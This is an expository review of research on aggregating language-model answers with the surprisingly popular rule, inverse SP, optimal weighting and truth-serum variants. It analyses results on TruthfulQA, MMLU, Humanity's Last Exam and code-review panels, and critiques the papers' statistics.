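The largest gain over choosing the most probable answer was 24 percentage points, with LLaMA-2 7B. Much of that gain reflects a weak baseline. Questions have 7.6 candidate answers on average, about 3.5 of them true, so a random pick would be right roughly 46% of the time. Choosing the most probable answer did worse than that with every model. One reason is that a sentence's probability shrinks with every word, which favors short answers. Adjusting for length removed most of the problem for the LLaMA-2 models, and the ratio beat the adjusted baseline by only four to seven points.

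Subtracting one probability from the other, as the SP rule does with shares, brought almost no benefit and often lowered accuracy slightly. This is probably because a whole sentence is so unlikely after a lone question mark that subtracting that probability changes very little.

With LLaMA-2 7B, the ratio beat the most probable answer in 28 of the 38 question categories, tied in three and lost in seven. The biggest gain was in "Confusion: People", which rose from 4% to 74%. "Confusion: Places" rose from 33% to 93%. In both categories, the tempting wrong answer is presumably a famous name, like Amsterdam in the question about the Dutch government.

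The losses were also large, with accuracy falling from 75% to 8% on "Misinformation", from 60% to 10% on "Politics" and from 86% to 29% on "Logical Falsehood". In many of the categories where the ratio did worse, the right answer is "I have no comment", because Lin and colleagues count any answer that avoids a false statement as truthful. That phrase can follow almost any question, so no particular question makes it much more likely. "Logical Falsehood" includes questions such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?" A sentence denying that they are is unlikely after the question but even less likely anywhere else, so it can get a high ratio.

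### Rare phrases and minority beliefs

A human meta-prediction is about a particular question, but Goel's denominator measures only how often a phrase follows a question mark. Two sentences that express the same belief can therefore have quite different denominators.

The two quantities are related when a wrong answer is tempting because it is famous, but not when the misconception is specific to one subject. "Philadelphia" is common in text for the same reason that people think of it as Pennsylvania's capital. "Seven years of bad luck" is rare in most contexts but common after a question about broken mirrors, so the ratio should favor the superstition. Yet LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy on "Superstitions" rose from 50% to 68%. Correcting for fame can hardly explain that, so something else must also have helped, possibly the wording of the answers.

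The wording of the answers does reveal a good deal about which ones are true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple set of rules could in theory reach 79.6% on a multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). They tried to match the two in format and length, but *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a basic classifier could still choose the true answer 68.9% of the time from six stylistic features. True answers tended to be longer and more hedged, and 25% of them began with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Goel used the original lists and noticed that giving more weight to an answer's rarity and less to the question could appear to improve the results further.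 He rejected this as a general method because it nearly ignores the question.

The choice of questions also favored the ratio. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then added 380 untested questions that they expected people and models to get wrong. On questions chosen this way, almost any method that departs from a model's first choice has an advantage. The filter alone does not explain the result, because with LLaMA-2 7B the ratio gained 25 points on the filtered questions and 23 on the others. But the people who wrote both groups were looking for questions that models would fail.

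Goel checked that the ratio was not just reversing the model's choices. With LLaMA-2 7B, using the ratio instead of the most probable answer changed 313 wrong answers to right ones and 120 right answers to wrong ones. Both methods were right on another 161 questions and wrong on 223. The ratio was therefore right on 58% of the questions where the most probable answer was wrong, and on 57% of those where it was right. If the same rates held for ordinary questions on which the most probable answer was right 80% of the time, switching to the ratio would reduce accuracy to 57.5%.

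They need not hold, and Goel ran two further tests to look for such harm. In COPA, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and in StoryCloze, the right ending to a short story. With LLaMA-2 70B, the ratio left accuracy on COPA at 88% and raised it on StoryCloze from 77% to 85%. The only loss on either test was one point, for one GPT-2 model on COPA. But Holtzman and colleagues had already found gains of four to five points on both tests with the largest GPT-3 model, and had attributed them to competition between phrases. Their ratio can also considerably reduce accuracy on straightforward factual questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

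Goel left out fine-tuned models and closed ones such as GPT-4, so his figures do not show how the ratio would perform on current assistants. Stronger models also make fewer errors on this benchmark for the ratio to correct. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, was probably already close to human performance on the two-answer version. Later work on panels of language models moved away from phrase frequencies, and in 2025 researchers began to estimate meta-predictions from how often the models' answers match.

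## 2025: predictions estimated from how models' answers coincide

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted how often each pair of language models agreed across a large set of questions. They used these counts as meta-predictions, so the models only had to vote. They argue that the SP rule does worse than a majority vote with these predictions, and they propose a variant, *Inverse Surprising Popularity* (ISP), which usually did better than a majority vote in their tests.

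### From past answers to predictions

Suppose that model j has answered "B" to a question. To predict what model i will say, Ai and colleagues look at all the questions to which j answered "B" and calculate how often i answered "A", "B" and so on:

predicted chance that i answers s if j answers a = (questions where i answered s and j answered a) / (questions where j answered a).

This count needs no answer key. But "B" stands for something different on every question, so the count doesn't depend on what the answers mean. It may reflect a model's bias toward the letter B, or an examiner's habit of putting the right answer there. Ai and colleagues therefore randomly shuffle each question's options before asking it, which makes the right answer equally likely to have any letter. If the order of the options doesn't influence the models, all that matters is whether two answers match.

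Let p_i be the accuracy of model i and K the number of options. If the models' errors are independent and fall evenly on the wrong options, two models agree with probability

c_ij = p_i × p_j + (1 − p_i) × (1 − p_j) / (K − 1).

On questions with two options, a model that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time agree on 74% of the questions if their errors are independent.

Ai and colleagues compare three ways to improve on a plain vote count. *Optimal Weight* gives each model's vote a weight of

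ln[(K − 1) × p_i / (1 − p_i)].

With two options, a vote from a 90% accurate model is nine times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. For a 60% accurate model, the factor is 1.5. The factors for independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the two votes get weights of 2.20 and 0.41. A model that guesses gets zero weight. Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other rule based on the votes and the accuracies is right more often. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the weighting to a 1982 paper by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the two-option version and also notes that it is optimal when the models' errors are independent.

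The SP rule takes the number of votes for an answer and subtracts the number predicted from the other models' votes. For each model, it averages the predictions that follow from each of the other models' answers. ISP instead averages the predictions that would have followed from the answers they did *not* give. If model j answered yes, ISP predicts the others' votes as if j had answered no. It swaps the predictions because, under SP, a vote for the right answer also raises the predicted number of votes for it, which makes the answer less surprising. After the swap, the vote lowers the predicted number and so raises the answer's score.

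Optimal Weight needs to know the accuracies, so Ai and colleagues also estimate them without an answer key. Their first method, *OW-L*, searches for the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement rates. With three models and two options, this takes one line. If the first and second models agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then the first model's accuracy p satisfies

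(2p − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1) × (2 × 0.66 − 1) / (2 × 0.62 − 1) = 0.64,

so p is 0.9. It could also be 0.1, because three models that are usually wrong agree as often as three that are usually right. The method has to assume that the models beat chance. The second method, *OW-I*, treats ISP's choices as a provisional answer key and counts how often each model matches it.

### Two weighted votes

After the shuffling, the SP rule and ISP turn into simple weighted votes. Let C_j be the average rate at which model j agrees with the other models. When j votes for an answer, the answer gains one vote, but SP also predicts C_j more votes for it and (1 − C_j)/(K − 1) more for each of the other answers. The vote therefore improves the answer's position relative to the others by the first of these amounts, and the same calculation for ISP gives the second:

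SP weight of model j = K × (1 − C_j) / (K − 1)

ISP weight of model j = 1 + (K × C_j − 1) / (K − 1)².

With two options, SP gives model j a weight of 2 × (1 − C_j), and ISP gives it 2 × C_j. SP therefore discounts models that usually agree with the others, while ISP favors them. When most models are better than chance, the more accurate ones tend to agree with the others more often, so ISP tends to give them more weight and SP less.

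An example from the paper has four models and two options. Two models are always right and two guess.

| | Each perfect model | Each guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the other three | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Weight in a majority vote | 1 | 1 |
| Weight under SP | 2/3 | 1 |
| Weight under ISP | 4/3 | 1 |

The rules differ only when both guessers are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. The vote is then tied at two each, and majority voting breaks the tie at random. SP picks the guessers' answer, by 2 to 4/3, and ISP picks the perfect models' answer, by 8/3 to 2. Over all questions, the majority vote is right 87.5% of the time, SP 75% and ISP 100%, as Ai and colleagues report.

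SP's discount can be large enough that one wrong guess ties with three correct votes. This can happen with three perfect models and one guesser, because each perfect model gets a weight of one third and the guesser gets a weight of one.

ISP stays much closer to a majority vote. With four options, its weights always lie between 0.89 and 1.33, so in a panel of four models, two or three votes beat one whatever the agreement rates are. With two options and models that are no worse than chance, the weights lie between 1 and 2, so three votes still beat one. In a panel of four, ISP can therefore break ties but cannot choose an answer that has fewer votes than another.

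ISP has slightly more scope to overrule a majority when the panel is larger. In a second example from the paper, four of nine models are always right and five guess. If all five guessers are wrong, they win a simple majority vote, but ISP gives each perfect model a weight of 1.375, so the four win by 5.5 to 5.

### What the ordering theorem says

Ai and colleagues call the right answer's excess over its predicted votes its *advantage*. For a majority vote, the prediction is simply an equal split, N/K votes for each answer in a panel of N models. They prove that if the models' errors are independent and no model is worse than chance, the right answer's expected advantage is at least as large under ISP as under a majority vote, and at least as large under a majority vote as under SP. The difference between the majority vote and SP is

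G = sum over all ordered pairs of different models i, j of (K × p_i − 1) × (K × p_j − 1)² / [(N − 1) × K × (K − 1)²],

and the difference between ISP and the majority vote is G/(K − 1). ISP thus starts from the majority vote and moves away from SP, by the full distance between them with two options and by a third of it with four.

They illustrate this with 10,000 simulated questions and four models that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. With two options, the expected advantages are 0.73 votes for SP, 1.00 for the majority vote and 1.27 for ISP. The accuracies follow the same order:

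| Rule | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 79.94% | 90.52% | 94.40% |
| Majority vote | 85.13% | 92.64% | 95.54% |
| ISP | 90.48% | 94.45% | 96.49% |
| Optimal Weight, true accuracies | 91.37% | 94.94% | 96.81% |
| Best single model | 90.34% | 89.94% | 90.05% |

With two answer options, the methods differ only on tied votes, which make up about 21% of the questions. The majority vote is right on half of the ties, ISP on about 74%, and SP, which always takes the opposite side from ISP, on the remaining 26%. ISP's only systematic mistake is to favor the 80% and 70% models over the 90% and 60% models when the two pairs disagree. Optimal Weight correctly favors the 90% and 60% models in that case.

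But advantage measures the average margin of the right answer, which can grow without changing any decision, and so without improving accuracy. For example, if four models are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions and all agree with each other equally often, every rule gives them equal weights. SP, ISP and the majority vote then always choose the same answer, apart from ties, yet the expected advantage is 0.77 votes for SP, 1.63 for ISP and 1.20 for the majority vote. In the plain-language summary of *Beyond Majority Voting* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Ai and colleagues write that they prove their method beats majority voting, but the theorem covers only the expected margin. The evidence on accuracy comes from the simulation and the tests on real questions.

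### Why a single misconception is invisible

In the Philadelphia example, people predicted that about 81% of votes would be "yes" because they knew that answer was tempting. An agreement rate is an average over thousands of questions, so it contains no information specific to the Philadelphia question.

Suppose that 100 models, each right on 82% of two-option questions, answer the Philadelphia question, and 65 of them say yes. In general, any two of these models agree about 70% of the time. The predicted vote share for "yes" is therefore

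0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 30% = 56%,

which is less than 65%. "Yes" is surprisingly popular, and SP confirms the majority's mistake. ISP does the same, since the models all have equal weights. If the same 65 models had given the correct answer to some other question, the votes and the predictions would have been exactly the same.

The SP rule fails in the same way when people expect most others to share their view, whatever it is. Here the procedure assigns that expectation to every model. The problem would remain without shuffling the options, because the counts would still pool unrelated questions. Luo and Liu's regressors at least estimated how classifiers vote on similar examples. So the theorem shows only that SP does worse in expected margin when its predictions come from pooled agreement rates, not that it is unsuitable for language models in general.

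ISP and Optimal Weight can still help when weak models outvote strong ones and leave the right answer in the minority. They identify models that are reliable across many questions, whereas the SP rule was meant to identify people who know something about a particular question.

### Tests on real questions

Ai and colleagues used a stronger and a weaker model from each of four families: GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, Qwen2.5 14B and 3B from Alibaba, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B from Meta, and Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini from Microsoft. Taking one model from each family gives 16 possible panels. They told the models to reply with a single letter and no explanation.

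The questions came from three sources. In 56,380 questions from UltraFeedback, the models had to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. MMLU supplied 109,820 exam questions with four options. The other 11,785 questions used records from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that makes automated health calls to pregnant women and new mothers in India. The models had to predict whether a woman would listen to the next call for at least ten seconds.

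For the panel of the four stronger models, the accuracies were:

| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| ISP | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

The gains over a majority vote are small but not due to chance. On MMLU, OW-L corrected 1,821 of the majority's errors and introduced 659 new ones. Using the best single model would have been better on MMLU, but one would need an answer key to know which model that was. Adding the four weaker models to the panel lowered the accuracy of every rule on all three tasks.

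Such small gains are expected from a panel of strong models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six independent judges and found that learned weights barely helped when all the judges were good. With judges of uneven quality, the same method raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6%.

Across the 16 panels and three tasks, ISP beat the majority vote in 46 of 48 cases and OW-L in 47. The largest gain, 14.2 percentage points, came on ARMMAN with a panel of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Phi-4 and the two smallest models. OW-L scored 84.30% on ARMMAN with this panel and with the three others that included both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-4. The identical scores suggest that OW-L gave one model, probably Phi-4, enough weight to decide every question alone. Relying on one model can be sensible, but it is model selection rather than a way of combining answers.

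The results for SP do not always follow the theorem. SP was worse than the majority vote with all 16 panels on MMLU and with 12 on ARMMAN, but it was better with 15 of the 16 on UltraFeedback. For example, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger models from the other three families, the majority vote scored 68.01%, SP 70.75% and ISP 70.78%. If these panels behaved as the theory assumes, SP and ISP would break every tie in opposite ways, so they could not both beat the majority vote.

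A likely explanation is that the order of the options influenced the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A in 76% of the ARMMAN cases, and Ai and colleagues also saw position bias in the weaker models on the other two tasks. When a model favors A, both SP and ISP predict more votes for A, so A needs more votes to be chosen, which would correct the bias. This would be useful, but it would adjust for a preference among letters rather than recover information about the correct answer.

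Rozza and colleagues tested the rules independently on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice, with nine models of up to 3 billion parameters. The models' accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%, so there was much more for weighting to correct. The majority vote was right on 63.0% of the questions, ISP on 69.1%, and Optimal Weight, using accuracies from an answer key, on 73.0%. On a third of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer did not win the vote outright. The majority vote got 6.2% of these right, by winning ties, compared with 27.4% for ISP and 43.9% for Optimal Weight. Agreement rates can therefore recover some minority answers when a few models are much better than the rest. But the best single model, at 75.0%, was more accurate overall than either rule.

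### Wrong answers that models share

SP worked with people but failed with language models. Ai and colleagues suggest this is because models are generally more capable than human crowds, so the systematic biases that SP exploits are "much less pronounced". There would then be little for SP to correct, and more to gain from trusting the common answer.

Their own follow-up test makes this hard to accept. From the MMLU results of the four stronger models, they selected the 13,886 questions on which at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, and ran the rules again on these:

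| Rule | Accuracy on these questions |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 17.23% |
| ISP | 18.66% |
| Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | 24.79% |

The scores are low partly because of how the questions were selected. If two of four models share a wrong answer, the right one can get at most two votes, so a majority vote can be right only by winning a tie. If ties are broken at random, a score of 17.23% means that the right answer was tied on about 34% of the questions. On the rest, it had fewer votes than the wrong answer, so a rule that only breaks ties, as ISP does here, could not have scored above about 34%.

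Still, these questions make up 12.6% of the set, which is more than independent errors would produce. GPT-4o was right on 91% of MMLU and Qwen2.5 14B on 89%. Even if the other two models had been right only 75% of the time, two or more models would have chosen the same wrong option on about 5% of the questions if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Some of the excess may come from mistakes in the answer key, but much of it probably comes from wrong options that several models tend to choose. Rozza and colleagues also found that when two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The excess was 10.3 percentage points for models with a common origin and 11.6 points for the others, so choosing models from different families did not remove it.

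Shared errors also distort the agreement rates. ISP made about 11,300 errors on the selected questions, slightly more than the total for all of MMLU implied by its accuracy on the full set. This is probably because Ai and colleagues re-estimated the rates from the selected questions alone, where models that agree are often wrong. OW-L and OW-I have the same weakness because they use agreement as a sign of accuracy. On Rozza and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, they overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 and 10 percentage points respectively, although they ranked the models almost perfectly.

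The predictions contained no information about shared misconceptions, so SP's poor results do not show that language models lack them. The results are also limited to eight models from early 2025 or before, which had to answer without reasoning first. Current models would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but the results cannot show whether their remaining mistakes would be more alike or less alike.

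Ai and colleagues recognize that independence is unrealistic, since models tend to do well together on easy questions and badly together on hard ones. An extension of their theory therefore gives each question a level of ease α and each model an ability β, both zero or greater. The probability of a right answer is

e^(αβ) / (K − 1 + e^(αβ)),

and the models need to be independent only once the question is fixed. The ordering of the expected advantages survives, and the best weights are the abilities.

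The formula allows for hard questions but not misleading ones, because every model's accuracy falls to 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing, as α falls to zero, and can't go lower. But on a question that most of the panel gets wrong for the same reason, the typical model is less likely to be right than if it had guessed.

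## 2026: asking language models what other models will answer

Instead of inferring predictions from agreement rates, researchers can ask a language model to estimate a percentage, just as they would ask a person. Two studies in 2026 asked models how other models would answer. The surprisingly popular rule did about as well as a majority vote in one study and slightly worse in the other, but it had little chance to find a correct minority in either.

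### Five open models and four sets of questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues tested whether polling language models produces more truthful answers when nobody can check those answers (*Consensus is Not Verification*, 2026). They used five models that anyone can download: Gemma-3-4B from Google, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

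Every question had two answers to choose from. Thirty-five came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions that experts wrote to test AI systems. Another 100 were everyday yes/no questions from BoolQ, and 100 were short scenarios from Com2Sense that the models had to judge as sensible or not. A further 100, called Predict-the-Future, were about events that happened after the models' training data ended.

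In one prompt, the researchers told the model to answer only yes or no. In a separate prompt, they asked, "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" and then asked for the percentage that would answer no. In another, they asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. They collected 25 replies to each prompt from each model at each of two temperatures (the temperature controls how random a model's output is).

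They combined the answers in five ways: a majority vote, the answer given with the highest confidence, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the SP rule. The table compares the majority vote with the SP rule for each model's own 25 samples at the higher temperature. In each cell, the majority vote comes first.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Predict-the-Future | Com2Sense |
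|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.7% / 28.7% | 61.0% / 60.1% | 53.8% / 52.1% | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.7% / 11.2% | 79.9% / 80.0% | 49.3% / 47.7% | 38.9% / 45.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.7% / 8.4% | 80.0% / 82.0% | 45.4% / 50.4% | 41.2% / 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% / 22.8% | 77.0% / 75.9% | 50.0% / 50.1% | 28.3% / 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.2% / 25.4% | 69.9% / 72.1% | 52.1% / 52.0% | 77.1% / 75.3% |
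| Average | 18.9% / 19.3% | 73.6% / 74.0% | 50.1% / 50.5% | 46.4% / 49.7% |

On the first three sets, the two averages are within half a percentage point of each other. The largest difference on the exam is Qwen3-235B's gain of 5.2 points, or about two questions. The SP rule looks better on Com2Sense, but a problem with those figures makes them hard to use.

A study of this size could easily miss a small benefit, because the 95% confidence intervals extend about 10 points either side of each score on the sets of 100 questions and up to 17 points on the exam. It would probably have shown a large one, though. On the exam, single samples were wrong 72% to 90% of the time, which left many errors to correct, but the SP rule was right on no more than 29% of the questions with any model.

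The other rules did no better overall. Weighting votes by confidence averaged 73.8% on BoolQ, between the majority vote and the SP rule. Weighting by predicted popularity had mixed results on BoolQ, raising Gemma's score from 61.0% to 69.9% but lowering GPT-OSS-20B's from 79.9% to 66.9%. On the forecasts, every rule scored between 41% and 55%, about what random guessing would give. If none of the models had useful information about these events, no rule could have recovered the correct answers.

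### A set-up that favored the majority

The SP rule can overturn a majority only if the majority is smaller than predicted. When all 25 samples say yes, any average prediction below 100% makes "yes" surprisingly popular. If the average prediction is 85%, the rule chooses "no" only if at least four of the 25 samples say no.

Splits of that kind were probably uncommon. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues changed the temperature, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of 1,575 cases, and in 0.4% of Gemma's. This suggests that a model usually repeated the same answer. Polling one model 25 times is then more like asking one person 25 times than surveying 25 people, and if the model is always wrong about Philadelphia, its answers contain no correct minority view to recover.

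The vote shares and the predictions also referred to different groups. The prompt asked about "language models", but the scores in the table compare the predictions with 25 samples from a single model. A model could correctly predict that 60% of language models will say yes, yet say yes in all 25 of its own samples. The 40-point gap would then show only that this model differs from the others, and the rule would select yes whether it was right or wrong.

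The prompts and the software that read the replies may have weakened the test further. The prediction prompt included the instruction to "give just a number" but then specified a format with the words YES and NO. The software searched for a number after the word YES and recorded 50% when it found none, so a reply containing only a number was recorded as 50%. These 50% predictions push the SP rule toward the majority verdict, as they do when human respondents answer 50% because the task is too difficult.

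Asking for votes and predictions in separate prompts also removes the link between them. In the human studies, each person gave both a vote and a prediction. Here, the sampled votes were not paired with particular predictions, so nobody could check whether dissenting votes came with different predictions. The plain SP rule needs only the average prediction, but its theory assumes that each respondent's private evidence affects both their vote and their prediction.

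### Predicting the vote better than the truth

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' most general finding is that models predict what other models will say better than they judge what is true. Models' predicted vote shares correlated strongly with the actual shares, but their confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy. Models still agreed with each other on questions where their stated confidence was low.

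Accurate vote predictions don't require any knowledge of others' mistakes, so they don't show that a model has the skill the SP rule needs. Suppose the models in a group agree with one another on all ten questions they are asked, and are right on seven. A model that always predicts 90% agreement with its own answer will be off by only ten points each time, although only 70% of its answers are right. Because the 100% vote exceeds the 90% prediction on every question, the SP rule would confirm all ten answers, including the three errors.

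Better predictions would not necessarily help either. As with Luo and Liu's perfect regressors, exact predictions would leave no gap between predicted and actual votes for the rule to use. A strong correlation between predictions and votes shows that the models anticipate agreement, but not that they know which questions mislead other models. The plots that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use to illustrate the finding have one point per model for each set of questions, so they average over the differences between questions that matter here.

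The researchers also asked models to produce random-looking output from meaningless strings of characters. Different models' outputs were correlated even though there was no correct answer to agree on. This is good evidence that models share habits of response as well as knowledge, but the experiment cannot measure how much those habits contribute to errors on factual questions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that when errors are correlated, no rule based only on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity can reliably make answers more truthful without outside verification. Tests of five rules on five models don't support so general a conclusion. The SP rule corrects the Philadelphia error, which is also a shared mistake. The experiments show only that these models' predictions, at least with these prompts, did not make such a correction possible.

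### Reversing the verdict on Humanity's Last Exam

The most striking number in the study comes from turning the SP rule upside down. On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the SP answer was right 80% of the time. With only two possible answers, this means that the SP rule itself was right 20% of the time. (Reversed SP is different from ISP, the rule that Ai and colleagues proposed, which usually sides with the majority.)

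The SP rule pointed to the wrong answer on 28 of the 35 questions (80%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 90%, so the small number of questions does not explain the result. Reversing a plain majority vote would have worked just as well as reversing the SP rule. By the scores in the table, the reversed majority vote would have been right 71% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, and 81% on average. The models' predictions therefore added nothing to the reversal.

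Like TruthfulQA, the exam was filtered. Its creators tried candidate questions on leading models of the time and kept those that the models failed. This filtering alone can produce the result. A model that guesses on a yes/no question should be right half the time, so a question that several models all get wrong probably leads models toward the wrong answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that any given model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on half of the candidate questions (the helpful ones) and a 20% chance on the other half (the misleading ones). The creators keep a question only if four models all get it wrong. They keep a helpful question with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 and a misleading one with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so more than 99% of the remaining questions are misleading. A new model will be right on about 20% of them, and choosing the opposite of its answer will be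 right on about 80%. On the original candidates, both strategies would have been right half the time.

Outside such a set, reversed SP would have done poorly. It would have been right only 26% of the time on average on BoolQ, and about half the time on the forecasts. Knowing when to reverse requires an answer key for at least some of the questions, as it did with the close votes of Luo and Liu's classifiers.

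Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted consensus as a warning that a question needs a search, a tool or a human to check it. They do not recommend the reversal. The exam shows why agreement should not count as proof, but it gives weaker support for treating agreement as a warning. On ordinary questions, models agree mostly because they know the answer, so if a system checked every question with a strong consensus, most of its checks would confirm correct answers.

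The paper also contradicts itself about Humanity's Last Exam. According to the discussion, the gap between votes and predictions changes direction from one set of questions to another and sometimes points away from the truth. An appendix says that the SP rule produces "large gains" on the exam and reduces accuracy on BoolQ. Neither claim fits the model-by-model scores, in which the SP rule gained 0.4 points on average on the exam and 0.5 points on BoolQ.

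The same appendix wrongly explains that people who know the right answer predict less support for it than other people do. In its own version of the Philadelphia example, informed respondents predict that 20% will correctly answer no, while uninformed respondents predict 5%. The informed respondents therefore predict more support for the right answer, as the theory requires. The formula in the appendix is correct, so the mistake may not have affected the results.

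The ICML 2026 version was retitled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its plain-language summary repeats that polling usually does not make answers more truthful, and again suggests treating agreement as a warning sign. The summary does not cover the SP rule's performance on the exam, so it does not resolve the contradiction.

### Majorities less accurate than their own members

The Com2Sense results have a different problem. For three of the four models, the majority vote scored far below the average single sample:

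| Model | Average single sample | Majority of 25 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.5% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.6% | 77.1% |

A majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter when questions mislead most voters, but a gap this wide requires a very unusual pattern of votes. The majority of GPT-OSS-120B's 25 samples was wrong on 58.8% of the questions. Even if every sample was right on all the other questions, the samples would have to be right about 40% of the time on these to average 65.0% overall. When the majority is wrong, at most 12 of the 25 samples (48%) can be right, so the model would have to be closely divided on nearly all the questions it got wrong.

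In that case, its majority answers would often change between runs. If each sample has a 40% chance of being right, two sets of 25 samples will have different majorities about a quarter of the time. The model's majority answer should then have changed on roughly 15% of the questions when the researchers changed the temperature. The reported rate for Com2Sense, across all four models, is 1.5%, the lowest of any dataset.

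A scoring mistake is a more likely explanation. For example, the calculation may have excluded unreadable replies from the single-sample average but counted them against the majority. Whatever the cause, the SP rule's leads of 4.5 to 6.1 points with these three models are little evidence of whether predictions help.

The same doubt applies to the paper's claim that polling often amplifies shared misconceptions. On the other three sets, the majority vote was never more than four points below the average single sample, and with GPT-OSS-20B on BoolQ it was almost six points above. These results support the weaker claim that taking 25 samples instead of one helped little.

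### Code reviews: less accurate but better calibrated

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, Liu used a panel of four language models to judge 871 items from code reviews. The SP rule and several variants of the Bayesian truth serum were all less accurate than a majority vote, by about one percentage point. A smaller test with 150 questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) showed the same pattern.

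A one-point difference between two methods can be statistically significant if nearly all the items on which they differ favor the same method. Liu used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If the methods were equally good, each should win about half of these items. The probability that either method would win all n by chance is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

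For the SP rule, Liu reports a p-value of 0.0078, which this formula gives for n = 8. Losing eight of 871 items is a drop of 0.9 percentage points, which matches the reported gap. The SP rule therefore appears to have turned eight correct verdicts into wrong ones and corrected no errors. The p-values for two of the truth serum variants, 0.031 and 0.0039, match n = 6 and n = 9. The differences remained significant after Liu adjusted for the number of comparisons.

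With four models and two possible verdicts, the rule has few opportunities to change the result. It cannot overturn a unanimous vote unless every model predicts complete agreement. To overturn a vote of three to one, the average prediction for the majority answer must be above 75%. If all four models predict that 80% of the others will agree with them, the average is only 65%, and the majority stands. If the three predict 90% and the dissenter predicts that 60% will disagree with it, the average rises to 82.5% and the dissenter's answer wins. An informed minority should predict that it will be outvoted, as this dissenter does. If any of the eight lost items followed this pattern, the dissenting model correctly predicted that it would be in the minority but gave the wrong verdict. Others may have been ties that the two rules broke differently.

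The panel also made few errors to correct. On the hardest group of items, it already did so well that one of Liu's statistical tests could not detect a difference between the methods. Liu therefore withdrew a claim that the panel was better than the best individual reviewer until a harder set of items is available.

The truth serum variants did better on *calibration*, which measures whether an answer's stated probability matches how often such answers are right. If a well-calibrated system gives 90% confidence to 100 verdicts, about 90 are correct. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Every variant reduced this error by 21% to 32% relative to the majority vote.

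A method can lose accuracy and gain calibration because the two depend on different things. Accuracy changes only when the verdict changes, while calibration also depends on the confidence attached to verdicts that stay the same. Suppose that four models judge 1,000 items, and the majority vote uses the vote share as its confidence. The numbers are invented:

| | Majority vote | Method with lower confidence |
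|---|---|---|
| 800 unanimous verdicts: confidence | 100% | 97.5% |
| 800 unanimous verdicts: accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| 200 divided verdicts: confidence | 75% | 70% |
| 200 divided verdicts: accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| Expected calibration error | 7.4 points | 5.4 points |

The second method gets ten more of the divided items wrong, which lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. But it is slightly less overconfident about the 800 unanimous verdicts, so its calibration error is 27% lower. Liu explains the real results the same way, saying that the adjustment that shrinks the panel's confidence changes a few verdicts for the worse but also reduces extreme overconfidence.

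This benefit doesn't require asking for predictions. In the example, someone with a sample of checked items could see that unanimous verdicts are right 92% of the time and divided ones 70% of the time, and report those figures as the confidence. The calibration error would fall to zero with no loss of accuracy. A method can also have low calibration error without being able to recognize mistakes. Giving every majority verdict a confidence of 87.6% would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would not help anyone decide which verdicts to check.

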